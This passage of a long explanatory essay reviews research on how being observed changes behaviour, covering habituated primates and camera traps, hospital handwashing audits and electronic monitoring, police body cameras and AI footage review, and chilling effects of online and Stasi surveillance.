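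*Risk perception and terrestriality in primates* (2022) followed this process in two troops of chacma baboons in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. The chance that a baboon was watching the observer fell below 5 per cent after 95 days in one troop and 44 in the other, though the researchers call that threshold somewhat arbitrary. Baboons that called more and watched the observer more were less likely to be on the ground. Samango monkeys at the Soutpansberg site, by contrast, fed more freely near the ground when people were present. Researchers could therefore underestimate how much time monkeys normally spend on the ground while the monkeys still fear people, and overestimate it once the monkeys feel protected by them. The evidence comes from different species at different sites, so nobody has yet seen both errors in one group.

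Habituation changes the observers as well as the monkeys. During seven months of habituating moor macaques on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, two researchers documented changes in the behaviour of the monkeys and of the people who followed them, and interviewed scientists and local assistants about their progress. People's impressions of progress did not always agree with the measurements. The researchers came to think of habituation as a shifting range of tolerance, not a state that a group reaches and stays in. An observer who gradually learns to stand closer or to read a nervous glance will record different things even if the monkeys behave the same way, and field reports seldom allow for this.

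### Cameras with nobody behind them

Researchers can use collars and unattended cameras to check what human observers report, much as sensors were later used in studies of hospital staff. But animals may notice the equipment too. *Novelty Response of Wild African Apes to Camera Traps* (Kalan, Hohmann and colleagues, 2019) examined 2,078 video clips of 43 groups of chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas at 14 African sites. As far as the researchers knew, these apes had never encountered a camera trap.

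At least one ape looked at the camera in 611 of the clips. Bonobos looked in 82 per cent of their clips, gorillas in 58 per cent and chimpanzees in 25 per cent. Most apes that looked did nothing more. In 95 of those 611 clips an ape showed signs of fear, such as startling, retreating or calling in alarm, and in 104 an ape showed interest by approaching or touching the camera. Young apes looked for longer than adults. Apes living within five kilometres of a long-term research site looked for less time than others, which suggests that experience with researchers had made research equipment less interesting to them.

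In the Max Planck Society's *Wild African ape reactions to novel camera traps*, study leader Ammie Kalan recommends letting animals get used to new cameras before relying on the footage. The advice is sensible, but Kalan and colleagues found no sign that apes looked at the cameras for less time as their group encountered them more often. The clips may also understate the reaction, since an ape that notices a camera from the side and walks round it isn't filmed.

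Animals' reactions to cameras can distort estimates of how many live in a forest. Some methods calculate density from how often animals appear on film and how near they are, so the estimate is too high if animals linger in front of the camera and too low if they avoid it. *Animal reactivity to camera traps and its effects on abundance estimate* (2022) reports that chimpanzees in Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire showed attraction or avoidance in about 15 per cent of observations, compared with about 0.1 per cent for Maxwell's duiker, a small antelope. A correction that works for one species may therefore not work for another.

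Even so, cameras can record animals that nobody has habituated. *Camera Traps Document Infant Corpse Carrying Behaviour in Multiple Unhabituated Chimpanzee Populations* (2025) reports ten cases in which chimpanzees carried a dead infant, from a survey of 18 communities. The footage establishes that chimpanzees do this even where no one has habituated them. The seven communities where cameras recorded the behaviour averaged 0.46 cases a year, against 0.20 in ten habituated communities with human observers. This difference doesn't show that observers discourage the behaviour, because the higher rate leaves out the eleven communities where cameras recorded no cases, and infants may die more often in some places than in others.

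### Where the two camps agree

The capuchin and baboon results conflict less than they seem to. A baboon that steps a few metres aside for a person has reacted to an observer, but towers with an average error of 42 metres would never detect it. Crofoot and colleagues claimed only that observers had not greatly changed how far capuchins travelled or how active they were. They said smaller effects were possible, and they expected larger ones in solitary species that live on the ground. Allan and colleagues did not measure how far baboons travelled on days without people. A followed baboon could cover its usual distance, eat roughly as much as usual, and still arrange its day to avoid sitting too close to the observer.

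Crofoot and colleagues included a condition with no observer, as did Nowak and colleagues. The two main baboon studies compared nearby people with more distant ones, so they show that distance matters but not how the baboons behave with no one there. The effect of any human presence could be larger than the difference between near and far, or it could be small beyond a few metres.

Only the sweeping claims on either side are incompatible. The samango experiment alone refutes the general rule that a habituated animal behaves as though nobody were there. Nobody has shown that animals never behave normally while they know people are present, though this is roughly how Mongabay sums up the growing research. The capuchins' speed is a reasonable counterexample, since the data leave room for only a modest change.

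How much an observer's presence matters therefore depends on the research question. Researchers measuring how far a troop travels in a day can probably rely on people following habituated animals. Those studying who grooms whom need to report how far away the observer stood and how shy each animal was, and those studying predation need data from days when nobody is there. Crofoot and colleagues suggested collars with motion sensors that can distinguish feeding from resting or keeping watch. Researchers could fit these to both shy and tolerant baboons and record on days with and without people, to measure how much each animal's behaviour changes when people are present.

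## Handwashing in hospitals and body cameras on police

Social scientists often call a change in behaviour under observation the "Hawthorne effect", after studies that began in 1924 at the Hawthorne Works, a factory near Chicago. In the first and most influential of these, the "illumination experiment", researchers varied the lighting and recorded how much the workers produced. Academics and popular writers later claimed that every change in the lighting raised output, even dimming it. On that account, the workers were responding to the researchers' attention, not the light.

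Nobody had formally analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and people believed the data no longer existed. The economists Levitt and List (2011) found them and concluded in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* that the famous patterns were "entirely fictional". They did find weaker signs of an effect, which the blog Organizations and Markets quotes from an earlier version of the paper in *The Hawthorne Effect Revisited* (2009). Output tended to be higher while an experiment was under way, and it responded more to the experimenters' changes in lighting than to natural ones. If only visibility mattered, both kinds of change should have had similar effects, so the workers may have been responding partly to somebody deliberately changing the light. But an experimenter's changes may also be more sudden than natural ones.

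The term "Hawthorne effect" covers several mechanisms. A Hawthorne worker might have worked harder because she felt self-conscious, because she feared that a supervisor would see the figures, because she liked the attention, or because she learned from being told how much she was producing. Self-consciousness should fade as people stop noticing the observer, whereas fear of a supervisor should last as long as supervisors act on the record. Anything people learned should persist after the observer leaves. The data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments are too limited to separate these mechanisms, but hospitals have much better records.

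### An auditor in the hallway

Hospital auditors stand on a ward and count how often staff clean their hands when they should. Dispensers that log every use keep recording after the auditor leaves. Srigley, Gardam and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, collected these records for eight months in two units of a Canadian teaching hospital, using a system that also tracked where the auditors were. According to Medical Xpress' *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (2014), 60 staff had volunteered for the electronic monitoring but did not know what questions the researchers would ask. The auditors wore white coats and did not announce themselves.

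During 12 audits, staff used each dispenser within sight of the auditor 3.75 times an hour and each dispenser out of sight 1.48 times an hour. The dispensers in sight had averaged 1.07 uses an hour during the previous week, and 1.50 in the one to five minutes before the auditor arrived. The jump to 3.75 came only once the auditor was there, so a busy time of day cannot explain it. Use did not change significantly inside patient rooms, where auditors seldom went.

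These figures count uses of a dispenser, not how often staff cleaned their hands when they should have. If staff were already doing so more than about 40 per cent of the time, a rise from 1.48 to 3.75 would mean they were cleaning their hands more often than they needed to. Some of the extra washing may therefore have been for show. Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, in *Out of sight, out of mind*, also found that an auditor's presence raised dispenser use on two transplant wards in Toronto, from 3.98 to 9.86 times an hour in the nearest room. Across the whole study, staff cleaned their hands on 40 per cent of the occasions that called for it. If that average also held in the nearest room, staff near an auditor either cleaned their hands practically every time they should have or sometimes did so needlessly. The effect was weaker further from the auditor and lasted no more than an hour after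 the auditor left.

Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, found an even quicker return to normal in a German intensive care unit. They installed dispensers that logged each use and gave staff six months to get used to them. A trained student then openly observed ten morning sessions. Staff cleaned their hands on 70 per cent of the occasions when guidelines required it, but dispenser use fell back to its usual level as soon as each session ended. The researchers estimate that the figure without an observer was about 53 per cent, based on a 24 per cent fall in dispenser use. However, their averages of 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the student present and 2.6 on other days amount to a fall of a third, which would put the figure nearer 47 per cent.

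The identity of the observer also mattered. When a well-known hygiene specialist observed the same unit over the years, staff reached 80 to 85 per cent. The student's presence affected how often staff cleaned their hands, but had little effect on how much disinfectant they used each time.

The size of the effect varies widely. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compared open observers with covert ones, most of them medical students, in a single teaching hospital. Compliance was 78 per cent in front of open observers and 55 per cent in front of covert ones. The gap was 30 percentage points for nurses and 11 for physicians. Purssell, Drey and colleagues, in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, reviewed nine studies of variable quality and found effects ranging from −6.9 to 65.3 per cent.

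Staff can also spread the effect by warning each other. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an infection-prevention worker described how a nurse would see the auditors arrive and tell colleagues on their ward round to wash their hands. Those colleagues then change their behaviour without having seen an auditor, so handwashing may differ from its usual rate even in parts of the ward that no auditor is watching.

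The electronic record also doesn't show what staff do when nothing is recording them. In the Canadian study, staff knew that the dispensers logged their use even when no auditor was around, yet the presence of an auditor in a white coat still more than doubled their handwashing. This suggests that people can disregard a machine's record and still be very sensitive to a human observer.

### Monitoring that stays on

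Electronic monitoring can make hospital staff clean their hands more often. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) studied 71 units in 42 hospitals that gave staff radio badges, which recorded when each person used a dispenser. The units introduced the badges at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate their effect from general trends in hand hygiene. Compliance rose sharply. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports an initial rise from 28.4 to 46 dispenser uses per bed per day, but it also gives 28.4 as the level in units that had stopped the monitoring, so one of the two 28.4 figures may be a mistake. Workers without badges did not change their habits.

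The gains kept growing until the twentieth month and then slowly declined. After three years, use had fallen back to its level in the first month of monitoring, still well above the level before the badges. Self-consciousness alone does not explain this pattern well, because it should have been strongest at the start. The gradual rise fits better with managers acting on the figures or colleagues coming to expect more of each other. Units with stronger norms of hand hygiene also gained more from the badges.

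Individual monitoring ended in nine units, and compliance there fell below its original level. The researchers suggest that the badges had crowded out people's own motivation to keep their hands clean. The evidence for this is limited because the units were not randomly selected, and staff in units that stopped monitoring may have lost interest in hand hygiene more generally. Either way, these staff had not formed a lasting habit after up to three years of monitoring.

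Feedback may work better when it teaches people something new. In *Multimodal Assessment of Hand Hygiene Quality*, staff saw images of the areas they had missed when cleaning their hands. A measure of residue on their hands fell by 24 per cent, and the improvement persisted after the feedback ended. The study had no control group, so other influences may have contributed. But it makes sense that people would keep using a better technique after learning it, and would drop a chore they had always known how to do. In the German unit, staff already knew when to clean their hands but did it less when the student was away.

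### AI recording in children's emergency care

A growing number of hospitals use cameras and microphones to record the resuscitation of children. AI systems use the recordings to document procedures, assess the team and train models. In *Who Is in the Room?*, De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026) worry that clinicians who know they are being recorded may show less emotion, avoid decisions that are unconventional but appropriate, and favour actions that are easy to document. A model trained on the footage would then learn "performance rather than practice".

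This position paper contains no measurements of how recording changes the treatment of children. It relies partly on the Canadian handwashing result, in which the observer was a person in a hallway, not a camera. It also cites a meta-analysis in which people reported changing their behaviour in front of cameras, but less often than in front of human observers. Qualitative research on video review in paediatric trauma care is closer to the paper's subject, and suggests that such review affects decisions and restrains the expression of emotion.

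The harm this bias does would depend on what the model is for. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict infections from audited handwashing. The audits report 70 per cent compliance, but the staff's real rate is closer to 50. The model will learn to associate 70 per cent compliance with the infections that occur at about 50, so it will predict too many infections in a ward that really reaches 70. But a model that teaches students when to wash their hands would learn more from the audited sessions, because staff follow the guidelines more closely in them.

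Emergency care is harder because guidelines do not settle every decision. A doctor who chooses the option that is easiest to defend on video may give worse care than usual, and a model could copy this as good practice. The record may also leave out difficult work. Gould, Lindström and colleagues (2020) report in *Electronic hand hygiene monitoring* that health workers avoid complex procedures while someone is observing them, although staff are less able to postpone these when a child has stopped breathing.

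De Masi and colleagues want hospitals to compare how teams communicate with and without recording. This would test their worry directly, but researchers would still need a way to observe the unrecorded teams. They also argue that the same camera can serve as surveillance from above or help a team examine its own work, depending on who controls the footage. That control may well affect how clinicians feel about the camera, but nobody has shown that it brings their recorded behaviour closer to their normal behaviour.

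### Body cameras in Washington, DC

Many people expected police body cameras to have a "civilising effect", with officers and civilians both behaving better because they know they are being recorded. A much-cited 2012 experiment in Rialto, California, suggested that cameras calmed encounters, according to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*. In later randomised trials, police use of force rose at some sites and fell at others.

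*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, reports a much larger test with the Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, DC. The researchers randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. The department introduced the cameras one district at a time between June 2015 and May 2016, and the researchers compared the two groups over the 212 days after cameras arrived in each district. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos each per year, compared with 14 for the others, so the two groups did differ in how much they were recorded.

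The main analysis covered the 1,922 officers in the seven ordinary districts. The table gives three of the main results, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome, per 1,000 officers per year | Estimated effect of cameras | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported uses of force | +74 | −97 to +245 |
| Civilian complaints | +57 | −23 to +137 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | −128 | −671 to +415 |

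All three intervals include zero, as do those for the other policing and court outcomes. The data make it unlikely that cameras prevented more than about one reported use of force per ten officers a year.

The researchers considered several explanations for the lack of effect. Officers and civilians may not notice the camera in a tense encounter, or they may get used to it. Washington might be unusual, although the result was much the same in all seven districts despite large differences between them. The cameras might also have improved the behaviour of officers without them, since about a third of calls involved both kinds of officer. In that case, force and complaints should have fallen in both groups after the cameras arrived, but neither group changed. Finally, phones and street cameras may already have been filming the police so often that one more camera made no difference. However,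 the researchers also found no effect on force used at night, when fewer other cameras would be recording.

Officers may also have left their cameras off, but on 98 per cent of days in 2016 the department averaged at least one video for each call involving a camera-wearing officer. A bigger difficulty is that officers themselves reported the uses of force. Those who wore cameras may have reported incidents they would otherwise have left out, because footage could expose the omission. This extra reporting could have hidden a real fall in force. The researchers think it implausible that cameras had a large effect on unreported force and almost none on reported force, but they had no data to check this.

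### When software reviews the footage

A body camera does little to deter misconduct if nobody watches the video. Police departments usually review only a small fraction of their footage, and Umansky and Farooq (2023), in *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras*, found that departments routinely refuse to release it, even when officers kill someone. Software can now review all the footage. Truleo, for example, rates how professionally officers behave, and supervisors can use it to spot bad habits or send an officer a compliment with a clip attached.

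*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two preregistered randomised trials of AI review. Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina led the research at the police department in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). In Aurora, which was under a legally binding reform agreement, officers had fewer encounters classed as substandard. In Richland County, which had no such outside oversight, deputies had more encounters classed as highly professional.

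Profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57 per cent among 220 Aurora officers over six months, according to an executive summary of the research cited in The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. The Richland County trial involved 180 deputies, according to Stirm Group's *Study*, a press release promoting the product. The researchers attribute the different results to the agencies' circumstances. That is plausible, but comparing two agencies cannot establish it, since they also differ in many other ways.

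A six-month trial in two Arizona departments gave weaker results. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* found that officers whose footage Truleo analysed received more high ratings for professionalism, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one department, Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined the two departments, but those results depended on how the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. According to Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*, the departments have just under 100 officers between them. A trial that small could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a few incidents could have produced a false one.

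In the Washington trial, Yokum and colleagues varied who wore a camera, whereas the AI trials varied whose footage the software reviewed. The AI trials come closer to testing whether review matters, but they cannot separate the effect of knowing about the review from the effect of the feedback and supervision that came with it.

Another problem with the professionalism scores is that the same system influenced the officers and measured the result. An officer who learns which words lower the score can avoid them without treating anyone more fairly. *Artificial intelligence in police research* offers some reassurance, since all five AI measures it tested correlated with measures from trained human observers. But Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) describes tests in which models got basic details wrong in one case in four, such as whether an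 officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. Counting swear words is probably easier, so a score based on language may be fairly accurate and still miss the most serious events in an encounter.

### Why handwashing changed more than policing

Nurses and police officers both work under clear rules, so having a rule cannot explain the difference, but the handwashing rule is much easier to follow. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists three conditions that affect the size of the Hawthorne effect: many opportunities to observe the behaviour, low initial compliance, and ease of complying. Handwashing meets all three. A nurse who sees an auditor can use a dispenser immediately, and again a few minutes later. Police use force less often, and an officer deciding whether to use it may be frightened or believe it is lawful. Even an officer who badly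 wants to look good on camera may see no other option.

A visible human observer clearly helps but isn't necessary. The observer in the white coat had an effect that the dispensers' records did not, but the badges raised handwashing for years without an auditor in the corridor, probably because they tied each use to a named person whose managers might see the figures. A body camera also identifies the officer, but the officer may reasonably expect that nobody will watch the video. If so, the camera is more like the Canadian dispensers than the badges.

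Habituation is a less convincing explanation for the Washington result. The researchers began counting on the day the cameras arrived, so a strong early effect should have shown up in the seven-month average even if it later faded. For habituation to explain the result, officers would have had to get used to the cameras almost immediately. That is possible, since the capuchins stopped pulling at their collars within two weeks, but hospital staff were still responding more strongly to their badges after a year and a half.

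The AI trials fit the explanation that people change their behaviour when it is reviewed and the change is easy. Aurora's officers swore at and insulted people less when software reviewed all their footage, and avoiding such language takes little more effort than pressing a dispenser. The evidence that review also reduces the use of force comes mainly from one small department in Arizona.

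## Internet use under mass surveillance

People who read or search online can't tell whether anyone is recording them. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme that collected data from large internet companies, and "Upstream" surveillance, which tapped the cables that carry internet traffic. The public learned of this surveillance in June, but the NSA had been doing it for years, so comparing internet use before and after that month is a natural test of how people behave once they believe someone may be watching.

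A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful acts because they fear the consequences of being watched. American courts have been sceptical about it. In February 2013, four months before the Snowden leaks, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because it found the feared harms too speculative. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose 1978 statement of the theory is an early classic, admitted that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". The effect is hard to measure because nobody can directly count the pages people decided not to read.

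### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) looked for these missing readers in Wikipedia's traffic records. He took the terrorism keywords from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and found 48 matching articles in English, such as "Dirty bomb", "Suicide attack" and "Hamas". He used the list to choose topics that might worry readers, and didn't assume that they knew about it. The articles had about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

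Average monthly views fell by 19 per cent after the leaks, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. But an average can fall because traffic was already declining, so Penney fitted one straight line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after:

views = b₀ + b₁ × (months since the start) + b₂ × (0 before June 2013, 1 after) + b₃ × (months since June 2013).

Here b₁ is the monthly growth before the leaks, b₂ is the sudden jump or drop in June, and b₃ is the change in monthly growth afterwards. Researchers call this an interrupted time series.

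With all 48 articles included, the sudden drop was 995,085 views, over 30 per cent of the total for May. The "Hamas" article distorted this result. It usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 928,533 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting. Without that article, the sudden drop was 24 per cent, and monthly views went from growing by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month.

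English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15 per cent of its views that June. Penney therefore compared the terrorism articles with others he thought unlikely to worry readers. The table gives the sudden change in each group. The figures in brackets allow for one month's traffic tending to resemble the previous month's.

| Articles | Change in June 2013 | P |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without "Hamas" | −24% | below 0.001 |
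| 30 of these that raised most privacy concerns | −26% (−25%) | below 0.001 (0.002) |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | −19% (−7%) | 0.010 (0.508) |
| 34 on infrastructure | −2% | 0.77 |
| 26 of the most popular | −7% | 0.53 |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | below 0.001 |

Penney describes the 19 per cent drop in the security articles as not statistically significant, but his own appendix gives a P value of 0.010. The corrected figure of 7 per cent suits his argument better, but a significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in another don't establish that the groups differ. On the corrected figures, the terrorism articles fell by 18 percentage points more than the security articles, with a rough 95% interval of −7 to 43. The gap with the infrastructure articles is clearer, at 24 points with an interval of about 5 to 44. However, infrastructure articles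 such as "Bridge" are much less similar to the terrorism articles than the security articles are, so more things besides surveillance could explain that gap.

### The Boston bombing and other objections

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's research in a lawsuit against the NSA. Salzberg (2019), a statistician hired by the government to respond to that research, argued in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* that the fall in views of the terrorism articles began too early for the leaks to have caused it. Views peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May. A model that allows only one break, in June, may show a significant break there even if the real turning point came earlier.

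Penney (2019) replied in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* that he had picked June because of the theory he was testing, and that searching the data for a peak would invite bias. He also compared models with a break in March, April, May or June, and the June model did best in 46 of 48 tests. Salzberg objected that many of those tests repeated each other. For instance, Penney had counted total and average views as separate datasets, although the average is just the total divided by the number of articles. None of the tests compared the June model with one that accounted for news events.

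Salzberg's objection is serious, and Penney's own estimates strengthen it. In the 30 most sensitive articles, fitted views almost doubled before the leaks, from about 446,000 a month in January 2012 to 855,000 in May 2013. The bombing came near the end of that rise, where extra readers would steepen the fitted line and make the drop in June look bigger. After June the line falls by about 12,000 views a month. By August 2014 it is back near 460,000, close to where it started, and a temporary surge of interest would produce much the same pattern.

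Penney pointed out that the four articles with the highest privacy ratings, "Improvised explosive device", "Dirty bomb", "Car bomb" and "Ammonium nitrate", all fitted his hypothesis. But these are also articles that someone might look up after a bombing. In one analysis, Penney replaced the 138,363 views that "Ammonium nitrate" had that April with 49,316, the average of March and May. Salzberg objected that the original number was not an error, so there was no reason to remove it.

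The time of year also affects Wikipedia traffic. A Wikimedia representative testified that English Wikipedia's traffic dips in summer because students are away, and Salzberg found significant seasonal changes in the article data. Penney saw no reason to expect large seasonal effects.

Penney's counts also left out phones. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, noted that mobile views were gradually replacing the desktop views he had studied. By Salzberg's calculation, the mobile share of English Wikipedia's traffic rose from about 12 to 32 per cent over the study period. If total interest in a topic had stayed constant, its desktop views would have fallen by about 23 per cent. The fitted views of the 47 terrorism articles ended roughly 15 to 20 per cent below where they began, so the move to phones could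 account for the whole decline. But it can't explain a sudden drop in a single month unless many readers switched at once.

Salzberg also looked at data up to 2018. After a rough adjustment for mobile views, the terrorism articles had at least as many readers in 2015 and 2016 as in 2012 to 2014. Penney had objected to such comparisons because Wikimedia had changed its definition of a page view, which is a fair reason to distrust small differences. Still, the later data do not support the long-term decline he thought possible.

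The courts never settled the argument. The district court ruled in December 2019 that Wikimedia had not presented enough evidence that the NSA was monitoring its communications (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023 (ACLU, *Wikimedia v. NSA*).

The leaks may well have deterred some readers in June 2013, but 25 per cent is probably too high an estimate. Penney himself reduces it to about 10 per cent after subtracting the general fall in Wikipedia's traffic, and that still includes any drop caused by fading interest in the bombing.

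### Google searches

Penney adapted his method from an earlier study by Alex Marthews, of the non-profit Digital Fourth, and Catherine Tucker, a professor at MIT. *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014) contains Tucker's summary of the study. Marthews and Tucker followed 282 search terms week by week in Google Trends, which shows how popular a search is but not how many people made it. Independent raters had judged how sensitive each term was. Some terms might get a person into trouble with the government, while others would only be embarrassing if a friend found out.

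American searches for terms likely to interest the government fell by about 5 per cent after the leaks, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described this as a "small but definite" change during a period when overall search volume kept rising. It called one press report's claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration.

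The change seems to have been brief, as Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that searches returned to their normal pace after a few months. It may also be less certain than the headline figure suggests. Salzberg notes that a 2017 version of the paper, which adjusted for more variables, appears to give a smaller effect that is not statistically significant.

The Boston bombing may have affected these results too, because the list included terms such as "dirty bomb". But it can't easily explain why users in other countries also made fewer personally sensitive searches, such as "gender reassignment", whereas Americans did not, according to Priceonomics. There is no obvious reason why interest in the bombing would affect those searches. Foreign users may have worried about anyone seeing their history, while Americans worried mainly about their government.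 This is plausible, but the search data can't confirm it, because they don't show why people searched less.

### Fear, uncertainty and conformity

In Schauer's account, chilling effects come from fear of legal punishment, made worse by uncertainty about the law. People who don't know exactly where a legal boundary lies will avoid anything close to it, including some things that are lawful. If this is right, chilling effects should shrink when the government publishes clearer rules or when people see that nobody gets punished.

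Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, argues that people under surveillance may also worry about embarrassing disclosures, fraud, or officials labelling them deviant, and that large-scale surveillance can make a whole society more conformist. Penney prefers this explanation for his results. He argues that fear of prosecution can't fully account for them because there was no evidence that anyone had been prosecuted for reading Wikipedia. His later work treats chilling effects mainly as conformity to social norms, in which people who are unsure how to act under observation do what they think others expect.

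Penney's argument from the lack of prosecutions is weaker than it looks, because people can fear things that rarely happen. They may also fear lesser consequences, such as extra questions at an airport.

Penney also relies on a survey of 415 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They answered several questions about each topic on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average answer was 1.95 for whether the government would cause them trouble for looking the topic up, and 2.62 for whether they would avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring people online. He takes the difference as a sign that people would avoid topics for reasons other than fear of prosecution.

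The ratings for individual topics suggest a simpler reading:

| Topic | Trouble with the government | Would avoid if monitored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvised explosive device | 2.82 | 3.46 | 0.64 |
| Dirty bomb | 2.72 | 3.45 | 0.73 |
| Attack | 1.92 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| Iraq | 1.60 | 2.25 | 0.65 |
| Pakistan | 1.59 | 2.22 | 0.63 |

People said they would avoid the topics they thought could get them into trouble, and the difference between their ratings of avoidance and trouble was nearly the same for every topic. Fear of trouble could therefore explain which topics they would avoid. The constant difference may come from the wording, since only the question about avoidance told people to imagine that the government was monitoring them.

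Conformity should lead people to do more of what their observers approve of as well as less of what they disapprove of, whereas fear of punishment would explain only the decrease. The hospital staff who apparently cleaned their hands more often than necessary near an auditor may be an example of the increase. Researchers could look for it online by checking whether people who learn of surveillance post more patriotic messages, for instance, as well as fewer critical ones. Counting views of terrorism articles can't detect an increase in approved behaviour.

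The survey also measured intentions, which are a poor guide to behaviour. Much research on the "privacy paradox" shows that people often say they care about privacy and then give their data away. Penney thinks his traffic results contradict this research, because readers seemed to act on their concerns. If much of the drop in traffic had other causes, the contradiction largely disappears. The average avoidance rating was also below the middle of the scale, so respondents did not think they were likely to avoid most topics, even if they knew about the monitoring.

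### The panopticon

In the late eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a circular prison called the panopticon. Its cells faced a central tower, from which an inspector could see any prisoner at any time. The prisoners could see the tower but could not tell whether the inspector was looking at them or was even there. Bentham expected them to behave as though he were always watching, which would let a few guards control a large prison.

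The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the panopticon, a prison design, famous in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He argued that prisoners in such a building come to police themselves, so controlling them takes less effort. He argued that schools, factories, hospitals and armies work in a similar way.

The modest version of this claim is that people who might be under observation act as if they were, because they can't rule it out. This is ordinary caution, like slowing down for a speed camera that may be empty. The much stronger version is that people absorb the rules so thoroughly that they keep obeying them when they know nobody is watching.

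A drop in traffic when people learn of surveillance would support only the modest version. To support the stronger version, researchers would need to show that the changed behaviour continues after people know for certain that the surveillance has ended.

The hospital evidence counts against the stronger version, at least for handwashing, because compliance fell below its original level after staff stopped wearing badges. But the staff had been observed only at work, and nobody had threatened them with prison. Decades of surveillance by a secret police force might have a more lasting effect.

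### East Germany after the Stasi

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on a large network of informers who reported on their neighbours, colleagues and friends. East Germany collapsed in 1989 and Germany reunified in 1990, so researchers can study what happened to people after the surveillance stopped. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared places with many Stasi informers per resident with places that had fewer.

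Simply comparing areas with more and fewer informers would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more of them where people were already discontented or distrustful. The researchers therefore compared areas on either side of administrative borders, where people lived in similar conditions but the density of informers could differ sharply. They also used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affected the number of informers but should have affected later trust and income only through that number. They based it on the Stasi's administrative structure, because some of the variation in informers came from how regional offices ran their operations rather than from what the local people were like.

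Lichter and colleagues found that areas with more informers had persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions after German reunification. They also found lower incomes, higher unemployment and less self-employment in these areas. An earlier version of the paper, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), reported less social activity and more people moving away throughout the 1990s and 2000s.

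This is much better evidence of a lasting effect than the Wikipedia traffic, because the researchers had a plausible way to separate surveillance from the reasons for it, and the differences lasted long after the informers had stopped reporting. The economic results are also consistent with the loss of trust, since starting a business usually means relying on partners, customers and lenders.

But the study doesn't show that people went on policing themselves. Someone who learned that a friend had reported on them might trust people less without still obeying the old rules. East Germans gained the right to read their Stasi files in the early 1990s, so some of the damage may have come from learning about the informers after the surveillance ended. The Stasi could also ruin careers and imprison people, and the density of informers probably reflects some of that harm as well as the surveillance.

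Migration further complicates the results. If the more trusting or enterprising people left heavily watched areas, those areas would have lower trust and fewer businesses even if no individual's character had changed. Surveillance would still have harmed those areas by leading such people to leave.

The comparison may also understate the Stasi's total effect. It compares places with more and less surveillance in a country where everybody lived under some. As with the chimpanzee communities, this can't reveal an effect that all the places share.

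### From search terms to conversations with AI

Marthews and Tucker (2017) argue in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that online surveillance reaches further than physical surveillance and is easier to study. They note that even the Stasi kept files on only a little more than a third of the population. Software can also process every message it collects, so surveillance is no longer limited by how many messages people can read. Unlike the prisoners in Bentham's panopticon, who didn't know whether the inspector was looking, people whose messages go through an AI system may be fairly sure that it processes all of them. They may still not know whether anyone will act on the result.

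The police trials suggest that this second uncertainty matters, since reviewing the footage seemed to change officers' behaviour more than the camera alone did. People might similarly ignore an AI system that scans public posts until it leads to a warning, a lost job or a visit from the police. But this is a guess based on a different setting, in which officers knew their own employer was reviewing them.

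None of the online studies above involved a chatbot, and people could be either more or less cautious with one. Viewing the Wikipedia article on ammonium nitrate reveals very little about the reader. Someone who asks a chatbot about it may also mention that they run a farm, are short of money and have quarrelled with a neighbour, all under an account with their name on it. This gives them more reason for caution than a Wikipedia reader has, but they may feel that the conversation is private and forget that it is logged.

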